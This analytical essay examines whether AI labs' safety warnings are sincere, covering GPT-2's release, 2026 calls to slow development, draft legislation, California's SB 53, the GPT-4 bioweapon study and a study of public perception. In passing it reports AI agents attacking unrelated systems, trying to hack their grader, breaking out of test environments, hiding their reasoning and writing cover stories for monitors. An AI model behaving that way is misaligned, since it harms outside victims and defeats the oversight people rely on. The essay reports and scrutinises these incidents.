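In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text it was given. Its best-known sample was a news report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, which OpenAI disclosed had taken ten tries. The company feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abuse. It published a research paper and a version less than a tenth of the size, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

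Newspapers reported that the model might be too dangerous to release. Some researchers thought the whole thing was a stunt, and complained that they couldn't check claims about a model they couldn't use.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then there was little point in withholding it, because two graduate students at Brown University had built and published their own copy for about $50,000 worth of computing. The worry about fake news had some basis, since people in a Cornell University survey gave the full model's writing nearly 7 out of 10 for credibility. But OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and no disaster followed.

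The publicity around GPT-2 may have helped OpenAI. In March 2019 the lab set up a company that could take investors' money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, though nobody has shown that GPT-2 led to the investment.

Whether a lab's warning is sincere is a separate question from whether it benefits the lab or is true. People still cite GPT-2 as proof that such warnings are marketing, but OpenAI's staff seem to have believed their warning about it, since they spent nine months on staged releases and studies of misuse. The warning also brought the company a great deal of attention. It was mostly wrong about GPT-2 itself, although people have since used stronger models for every purpose OpenAI listed.

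### The calls to slow down

The 2026 calls began on September 12 with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had started to help build its successors, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them.

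The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that labs let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-level access, that companies in democracies agree on common limits, and that governments then seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to letting in the evaluators.

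*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The labs made further statements on November 30. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include speed limits on AI building AI. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a British call for a global pact.

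Some coverage made these calls sound more drastic than they were. VandeHei and Allen (2026) headed their column, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, with "Stop us, please!" Two days earlier, Amodei had written that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic completed its share sale between Amodei's two essays. Trading began on November 19, ten weeks after his first warning and 11 days before his second. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the company raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the largest such sale in history. The shares opened at $111.50. They closed at just over $97, 17% above the sale price, while US stock indexes were at seven-month lows, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

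Five days after the debut, Axios published a warning that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had planned. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that many employees of the two labs no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models. Mills had more than two dozen sources, a lot for a story like this, but they included people outside the companies. Nobody had surveyed the staff, so "many" could mean fifty people or a thousand. The headline, "models too powerful to ever release", was also stronger than the article, since some insiders expected a solution.

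### How alarm could pay

A lab can profit from raising alarm about AI without lying. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, argue that announcing that a technology could destroy civilization "implicitly certifies its immense power". They compare the fear of AI to a moral panic, in which authorities stir up outrage against outsiders. Here, though, the people raising the alarm are selling the product and asking for enormous amounts of capital to build more of it. This mechanism is plausible, but showing that it works would require evidence about buyers or investors.

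Defenders of the labs reply that businesses don't want dangerous products, and that hardly any other sellers advertise to companies by warning about what they sell. Both sides have a point, because they tend to have different dangers in mind. A bank's security team may want a model that is dangerously good at hacking, to check the bank's own software, but the bank has every reason to avoid a model that attacks systems nobody asked it to attack. The warnings about GPT-2 and Mythos Preview were mostly about what people might do with a capable tool, so they also praised the models. Amodei's swarm is a much worse advertisement, and so is the claim by Mills's sources that the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write cover stories for the people monitoring them.

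Warnings may put off investors less than customers, since investors are betting on how powerful the technology will become. Anthropic's share price doesn't show how investors reacted. The company had no public share price in September, and a 17% rise in November is consistent with warnings that helped, did nothing, or hurt a company whose sales were growing fast. The second essay's effect is a little easier to study because the shares were trading by then. But on the same day, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards, and its rivals made announcements too. It would be hard to say which of these moved the price.

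Amodei provides better evidence that a reputation for caution helps with hiring. In the November essay, he writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He doesn't deny that Anthropic benefits from looking careful, and he couldn't easily do so, because this strategy works only if caution benefits a company.

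A warning about the future can also draw attention away from the present. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, makes this complaint in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story about what the labs stand to gain. She points out that armed forces already use AI systems to kill people. The story also lists hacking by AI agents among the subjects the labs would rather avoid, but Amodei's first essay gave a hacking incident as one of its two main reasons for slowing down.

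Warnings can also hurt a lab. President Trump called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX", and *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders. A lab that withholds a model also loses the revenue from selling it. Anthropic probably lost some revenue by restricting Mythos Preview, but it was selling a filtered model of the same class about two months later, so much of that revenue may only have been delayed.

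### Rules that burden rivals

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means an industry bending regulation to its own advantage. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks objected that the plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but companies making small custom models cannot.

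If risk assessments and audits cost $20 million a year regardless of company size, a lab with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. But a law that applied only to the few companies training the most capable models would exempt small firms, and the companies it covered could easily afford to comply. Whether the plan would protect Anthropic from start-ups depends mostly on which companies Congress chose to cover.

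Slowing everyone down could still benefit the leading companies, even if start-ups paid nothing. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argued that Anthropic could not afford to lose its place in an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue kept accelerating. This suspicion extends beyond the right. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

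The best evidence of what Anthropic wanted from Congress is a confidential draft bill that Politico obtained in October. The draft was lenient, which would be surprising if the company were mainly trying to overwhelm competitors with paperwork. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

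Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, raised more objections to the draft bill. Evaluators could certify themselves, so they would probably compete to offer labs the cheapest and least bothersome audit. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would be required to weigh the harm to the developer but not the harm of leaving the model on the market. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Hashim approved of its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

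This is a different kind of self-interest from the one Sacks described, because the draft would have protected Anthropic from the government more than from start-ups. Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained sensible policies it had advocated since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs conceded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

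### Whether they mean it

The best evidence of sincerity is what people said before they could profit from it and what they have since given up. Amodei was working on AI's risks in 2016, years before Anthropic existed, and a company spokesperson told the Associated Press that Anthropic had been calling for regulation for several years. But in 2023 Amodei thought that slowing down "made little sense", and he changed his mind when Anthropic was one of the leaders and had more to gain from everybody slowing down. He explains that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. That explanation is reasonable, but a self-interested person would give it too.

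In September, David Sacks suggested a simple test of the labs' warnings, according to Bolt (2026) in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. He argued that the labs don't need Washington's permission to slow down, so they could just do it if they were really frightened.

The labs have slowed development a little. Anthropic pushed back its release schedule and delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks, and an OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Six weeks is a real sacrifice in a race this close, but not a large one for a company that says the future of civilization is at stake. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build the next.

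A sincere lab could still have good reason not to go much further alone. If one company stops for a year and the others don't, the world gets nearly the same models from people who are less worried. Each lab may therefore prefer a general slowdown to a race, but still prefer racing to stopping alone. The labs may also need help from the government, because competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing on how fast to work. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging". But a lab that calls for a general slowdown gives up nothing unless its rivals do too, and Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would let labs do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

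Labs have also disclosed faults that outsiders would have struggled to find. Anthropic admitted that it had accidentally trained a model against its own written reasoning, which can teach a model to keep bad behavior out of the text that people check. Such admissions may win trust, which has commercial value, but a company that only wanted to look powerful could have disclosed a fault that made it look better.

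The October draft is the best evidence that the warnings are marketing, because it shows what Anthropic asked for when it didn't expect the public to read it. A company that expected disaster within a year or so would presumably want a regulator who could act quickly, and the draft would have made that hard. But the draft may reflect the company's views more than those of its chief executive. In December, Amodei said he had not read the text and that the team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). By then he had publicly proposed letting the government block both the training and the release of a model.

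Marketing is a less likely motive for the employees who talked to Mills. They could have lost their jobs for it, and much of their wealth was probably in their employers' shares. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reported that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, so most of them presumably still held many shares when the Axios story appeared. A report that a company can't safely release its best products would not obviously raise its share price. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, had already quit in September and called for a pause in a post on X.

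The staff's sincerity isn't evidence that their bosses are sincere, though. Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. The companies can also use a sincere warning to their advantage. According to the Associated Press, the labs treated Coxon's resignation as an opportunity to highlight their own safety efforts.

### Whether the danger is real

A profit motive makes a warning weaker evidence, but it isn't evidence against the danger. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a danger is real. A lab then warns about it, and you believe the lab would do so 90% of the time if the danger were real and 30% of the time if it weren't. The warning multiplies your odds by 90/30, from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a probability of about 43%.

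Now suppose you learn that warnings are so good for business that the lab would issue one 90% of the time whether or not the danger is real. The warning is then no evidence either way, and your estimate returns to 20%. You would have reason to go lower only if labs were less likely to warn when the danger is real. It is a mistake to dismiss a risk because the people describing it have shares to sell, or to believe in it because they sound frightened.

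Judging the warnings requires evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker's motives, and some claims have more of it than others. The attack by the swarm of agents is the best supported. It had a victim outside OpenAI, and METR, an independent evaluator, investigated it. The Associated Press also reported other recent cases in which labs' agents got out of their training environments and broke into outside websites. These incidents show that agents sometimes attack systems nobody asked them to attack, but not how often, because the labs haven't published how many agents they ran without trouble.

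Outsiders have also checked some of the claims about hacking ability. Their most thorough checks were of Mythos Preview, which proved capable of attacking weakly defended networks. Experts said the encryption attack of November 30 needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency group to review such incidents. Their reaction is more informative than Anthropic's announcement because they had no product to promote.

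The staff's fears are much harder to check. Mills's sources gave two main reasons for them. One is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests, also rewards it for finding ways to cheat. The other is that the strongest models now show less of their reasoning. Researchers outside the labs can study both problems in public models. But they can't use the models that frightened the staff, so they can't tell whether those models are as hard to control as the sources say. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic has started working with could check this for the public if they are free to publish what they see.

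In his botnet warning, Amodei forecasts that a swarm "could be capable" of taking over the internet by some point between March and September 2027. If no swarm has done so by then, he won't necessarily have been wrong, because he predicted only the capability, and the labs may have prevented a takeover by being careful. Evaluators could test the capability directly by releasing a swarm into a large, isolated copy of ordinary networks, with defenders on duty, and counting how many machines it captures and holds.

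## Reassuring safety statements and the law on false ones

The labs' loudest warnings are mostly about models they are withholding or have yet to build. They have more reason to be reassuring about the models they already sell and about how carefully they manage the danger. Until January 2026, a lab that made a false statement of this kind risked little more than its reputation, but now it can also be fined in California.

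### GPT-4 and biological weapons

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) reported that GPT-4, then the company's best model, gave people "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy on tasks involved in creating a biological threat. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. The biologists who had GPT-4 got a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Everyone did five written tasks, one for each stage from thinking of a weapon to releasing it. The graders didn't know who had used GPT-4.

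GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI said neither difference was statistically significant after it applied a Bonferroni correction.

Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time, a threshold of 0.05. Someone who runs five independent tests at that threshold has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. The correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with five tests it becomes 0.01 and the overall chance of a false alarm falls to about 5%. The stricter threshold also makes real effects easier to miss, since a result that chance would produce 3% of the time counts as significant in a single test but not as one of five.

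Chan objected that the five tasks were really one. Marcus had raised the same objection soon after the study appeared, and had guessed that the mistake was accidental. OpenAI had already conceded the main fact, stating in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

Chan and Marcus are right that the single test is the natural one for finding out whether GPT-4 helps at all, which is what OpenAI's headline was about. A separate test for each task is the right way to find out which stages GPT-4 makes easier. OpenAI also had a reason to treat the tasks separately, because it had deliberately given each one a different biological agent so that nobody would learn how to make one complete weapon.

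Marcus also made two weaker arguments. On each of the five tasks, biologists with GPT-4 reached a high score more often than those without it, which Marcus compared to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include better biologists, it would tend to come out ahead on every one. Marcus also noted that four of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 did well on the formulation task, compared with one of the 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of the five who did well would be in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

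The words "at most" were a bigger problem than the correction. OpenAI listed as a limitation that 100 participants were enough to detect "only very large effect sizes". The study couldn't rule out a moderate effect, so it couldn't show that the uplift was at most mild. The headline was therefore an overclaim, though OpenAI also wrote that GPT-4 may help experts find information about biological threats and that missing a real danger could be worse than a false alarm.

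Some readers found the study even more reassuring. A forum post about it was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs* on the viability of bioterrorism attacks. Its author later added a note about Marcus's objection. "Not significant" means a study failed to detect an effect reliably, which is very different from finding that there isn't one.

The study doesn't show that GPT-4 was dangerous either. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought neither it nor a similar RAND Corporation study should be considered conclusive, partly because both tested whether people could find information or write a plan, not whether they could make anything. The result was also soon out of date. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the company's high-risk level for biology.

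### Grading the White House promises

Labs also make promises about their own conduct. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the White House, and nine more companies signed on later. The promises included testing their models for dangers, protecting the models from theft and reporting what the models can and can't do, but nobody was put in charge of checking whether the companies did these things.

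Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta both got 67%, Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%.

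The results for individual items are more revealing than the totals.

| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence, of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Share safety information with the government | 2 |
| Test for every type of risk on the White House's list | 2 |
| Empower their trust and safety teams | 2 |
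| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI and its limits | 0 |

Every company kept its promise to report its models' capabilities, and those reports are also good advertising. OpenAI scored high overall but missed the item on reporting limitations.

The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Except for the promise on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish evidence. This matters most for the promise to protect models from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero, since a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. (Wang and colleagues give the average for this promise as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because no company scored above 67%, and five companies at 67% would bring the average to just 21%.)

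Some of the high scores also mean little. Companies averaged 92% for labeling AI-made images and sound, but half of them didn't make models that produce either, and most of that half got full marks automatically. The grading was fairly subjective, too. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 76% of them before discussing the rest, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. They blamed much of the disagreement on the promises, which were often too vague to establish what would count as keeping them.

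### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a more specific promise in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. According to a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's models reach a level before the safeguards are ready. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company to having adequate safeguards in place before training or releasing any model that could cause a catastrophe.

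The promise always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, traces how it grew. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. That is quite likely to happen in a close race, so the promise had become much weaker 16 months before Anthropic dropped it.

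It did so on February 24, 2026, with version 3.0. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to stop theft by foreign governments, for example, moved from the company's own commitments to its recommendations for everyone. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals that it calls public but not binding.

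In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- The capability levels had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either.
- Governments had done less than it hoped, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
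- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. RAND had described the highest level of security as "currently not possible".

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted by Futurism. According to Williams and Freund, the policy's supporters also argue that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it could trigger an expensive pause.

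These reasons are plausible, but they also favor a company that wants to keep selling better models. The first is the most awkward for Anthropic, because one might expect a cautious company to slow down sooner if nobody can tell whether a model has become dangerous. Anthropic says that it was cautious and added the relevant safeguards whenever it was unsure, but that uncertain results made it hard to persuade anyone else to act.

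Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they thought an honest statement of what it would do was better than a promise it wouldn't keep. They still worried that rivals would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and noted that Anthropic would largely be evaluating its own work. They also criticized the company for letting people believe that the old promise was binding.

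The strongest complaint about the old policy as a public statement is that a reader of the summary would have learned that Anthropic had committed not to train dangerous models without safeguards, but would have needed the footnote to learn that this depended on its competitors. The new policy is weaker but easier to understand correctly. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which is very different from promising to pause.

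### California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates some of these statements. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They can still make material changes to the framework, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. So the law wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise. Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for meeting its legal obligations.

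The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* prohibits developers of frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from misleading people about whether they are following their own frameworks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, "large" means annual revenue above $500 million, and a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

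The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. That excludes most of the harm people worry about day to day. A lab that falsely said its chatbot never gives bad medical advice wouldn't break this rule unless the advice could plausibly cause harm on that scale.

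The ban exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances", so a sincere but foolish belief isn't enough. OpenAI's GPT-4 study came out before the law, but it shows how the exception might apply. The correction was a standard method, and OpenAI disclosed in the same document that leaving it out would change the result. A court would probably find that reasonable, even though the headline was stronger than the evidence. The exception therefore protects many exaggerated claims that developers sincerely believe.

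The ban also covers exaggerated warnings, since it isn't limited to statements that understate risk. A lab that invented a catastrophic danger to make its model look powerful would be making a false statement about catastrophic risk, just as if it had hidden a real one.

Only California's attorney general can sue, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million and had no good-faith exception. Anthropic supported the bill. The maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the leading labs. The publicity would probably hurt them more than the fine.

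A rule against false statements could make labs more reluctant to discuss the worst risks, because saying less is one way to avoid breaking it. The law limits this by requiring large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Goldman (2026) reported that day, in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, that chief executive Sam Altman had said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. In the system card, OpenAI called this rating a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

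The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework requires extra safeguards for models rated "high", meant to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

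OpenAI replied that a model needs these safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy in its tests. It also admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the system card.

The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped international tests of autonomous work. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin is a lawyer at Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53. After reading the documents, he wrote that the requirement "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

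The dispute involves two separate duties: to follow the published framework and not to mislead people about following it. The good-faith exception applies only to misleading statements. If OpenAI sincerely misread its own framework, that might excuse its statement that it had complied, but it wouldn't excuse a failure to provide the safeguards. If OpenAI's clarification actually changed the framework, the company had to publish the modified version within 30 days.

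OpenAI's case is weaker because the explanation appeared at the same time as the model. If OpenAI had always read the rule this way, it could have clarified it earlier. But the accusation doesn't show that the model was dangerous or that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. OpenAI's precautionary rating also exposed it to the complaint. If a cautious rating brings legal trouble, a lab has a reason to be less cautious next time. Anthropic's old policy was said to create a similar incentive.

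Fortune changed Nolan's headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation, and moved the company's denial higher in the article.

Nobody has announced a fine or a finding against OpenAI. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. The argument resumed in July, after newer OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, quotes Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asking where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. His question is fair for the newer models, but their behavior isn't evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

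The July incident also raised a question about another promise. In its framework, OpenAI says it will "halt further development" of a model that reaches the highest level, "critical", until it has specified suitable safeguards. Several experts thought the models had reached that level. Johnston agreed, on a plain reading of the definition, but conceded that it left room for dispute, because it mentions finding unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws used in the attack might not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether it thought the models had reached the critical level, but promised a technical report after a review.

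### What securities law requires

Securities law covers far more subjects than SB 53, because it applies to anything that might mislead people who buy a company's shares. The main American rule, Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), forbids false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It also forbids half-truths, which mislead by leaving out something important. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The rule applies to private companies that sell shares as well as to listed ones.

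A launch post can break this rule if investors rely on it, but a violation is hard to prove. Investors who sue have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the falsehood cost them money.

The law is much stricter about the registration statement, the long document that a company files before selling shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue the company over a material error in that document even if nobody meant to deceive them. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November by selling about 980 million shares at $83 each. If such an error came to light and the shares then fell to $73, buyers could claim nearly $10 billion, less any part of the fall that the company could show had another cause. Liability on that scale gives a company much more reason to check its statements than a $1 million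 fine does.

A lab that sells shares has to be more careful in its filings than in its launch posts. Investors might find the filings more sober than the advertising, but few members of the public read them.

### Claims that none of these rules would reach

Consumer law fills some of the gaps. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and states have similar laws. State officials are already challenging labs' safety assurances under laws other than SB 53. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by disputing an OpenAI statement about ChatGPT's parental controls.

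Many of the claims examined earlier would still fall outside these laws. Kevin Weil's claim that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems was false, but it had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. An investor would struggle to show that it affected OpenAI's value, and probably few customers bought GPT-5 because of it. Meta came closer to breaking these laws when it used an experimental model's rating to promote Llama 4, since its shares trade publicly and developers might have chosen the model for its score. But Meta had labeled the version "experimental", and the rating was probably too minor to move the share price of such a large company.

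Vague praise is also generally safe legally. Courts call it puffery and assume that no reasonable person relies on it, so a lab can call its model a breakthrough or announce a new era. Sincere forecasts are hard to challenge even when they turn out wrong.

The largest gap in these rules is for true statements that leave out context. None of the rules specifically requires a lab to say how many problems its model failed to solve, how many versions it tested before publishing one score, or how much computing power a record result took. The bans on half-truths could apply in an extreme case, but someone would have to prove that the missing number made the statement misleading and mattered to a buyer or an investor, so the lab can usually leave it out.

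## What readers come to believe

Critics of the labs can document overclaims and missing caveats, but they have little evidence of how these affect readers, because few researchers have studied what readers end up believing. The most direct experiment so far tested a common complaint about writing about AI, that it describes software in words meant for people.

### An experiment on human-like wording

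For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) recruited 900 people in the United States with no background in computer science. Each answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages on the subject. The researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine reading-comprehension questions right, which left 815 people.

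The researchers assigned each person at random to one of five packets. Two were about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, and included excerpts from OpenAI's launch post for its o1-preview model. Another two were about recommendation systems, which suggest things to watch or buy on sites like Netflix and Amazon. Each pair presented the same content, once in human-like terms and once in neutral terms. For example, the human-like LLM packet said nobody fully understands how LLMs "think and make the decisions they do", while the neutral one said nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The neutral versions also tended to present AI as something people use, while the human-like ones presented it as acting by itself.

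The fifth packet, called "Doomsday", contained unedited excerpts from three alarming texts. One was Anthropic's June 2025 post about the blackmail experiment.

Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including whom people blame when AI causes harm and whether they expect it to replace doctors and teachers. The table shows the average change on the three outcomes with five-point scales. A plus sign means people became more positive about AI's effect on society, more confident in safety testing, or more worried about losing control.

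| Packet | Readers | Effect on society | Safety testing | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs, human-like wording | 175 | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| LLMs, neutral wording | 162 | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, neutral wording | 190 | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
| Doomsday | 97 | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

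Averaged over both technologies, the human-like wording changed each of these answers by only about 0.03 points. The packet's subject mattered much more. Relative to where they started, people who read about LLMs ended up about 0.37 points more worried about loss of control than people who read about recommendation systems.

Hou and colleagues judged their results with Bayes factors. Here, a Bayes factor is the probability of the data if the wording makes no difference, divided by the probability of the same data if it makes some. The researchers count anything below 3 as inconclusive and anything above 10 as strong evidence. With the two technologies combined, 12 of the 13 outcomes favored "no difference" by factors of 3.8 to 9.2. The result for the other outcome, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive.

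These factors depend on how large a difference the researchers considered plausible. They modeled the possible effects as a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of an eighth of the scale, or half a point on a five-point question. They called an effect of that size small but meaningful, yet even the Doomsday packet moved opinion of AI's effect on society by only 0.40. When they repeated the analysis with a curve half as wide, the number of outcomes favoring "no difference" for the LLM packets fell from seven of 13 to two, though none switched to favoring an effect. The experiment is good evidence that wording has no large immediate effect, but much weaker evidence against a small one.

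### What the Doomsday packet changed

The Doomsday packet changed people's views of AI's impact on society (Bayes factor of 147,324) and their confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of about 37).

Hou and colleagues found the effect on Doomsday readers' fears of losing control inconclusive, but they compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, and the questions had changed between surveys. The first survey included the easily accepted statement that AI can influence people's opinions, while the second included the statement that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in all five groups, probably because of this change. It fell least among the Doomsday readers, so they probably became more afraid relative to the other groups.

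This study comes closest to showing experimentally that a lab's own writing shifts opinion, and the shift it found was against AI. Anthropic's post was one of three texts in the packet, so its share of the effect is unknown. Most readers presumably knew that the blackmail was staged, because the comprehension test asked about it and 97 of 100 people passed, but they still became gloomier about AI. Adding "in a test" to the headlines about blackmail might therefore have made less difference to readers' opinions than one would hope.

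Both groups that read OpenAI's launch post became slightly more positive about AI, but so did the people who read about recommendation systems. The experiment had no group that read nothing about AI, so it can't show whether the post had any effect.

Participants also described a picture of someone talking to a chatbot, and the researchers counted the human-like phrases in their descriptions. Whether the LLM packet used human-like or neutral wording made no difference to the count, with a Bayes factor of about 18. Hou and colleagues report "strong evidence" that the Doomsday packet led people to use more of these phrases, but the Bayes factor for that effect was only 2.7, which is inconclusive by their own standard.

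### "Glosslighting"

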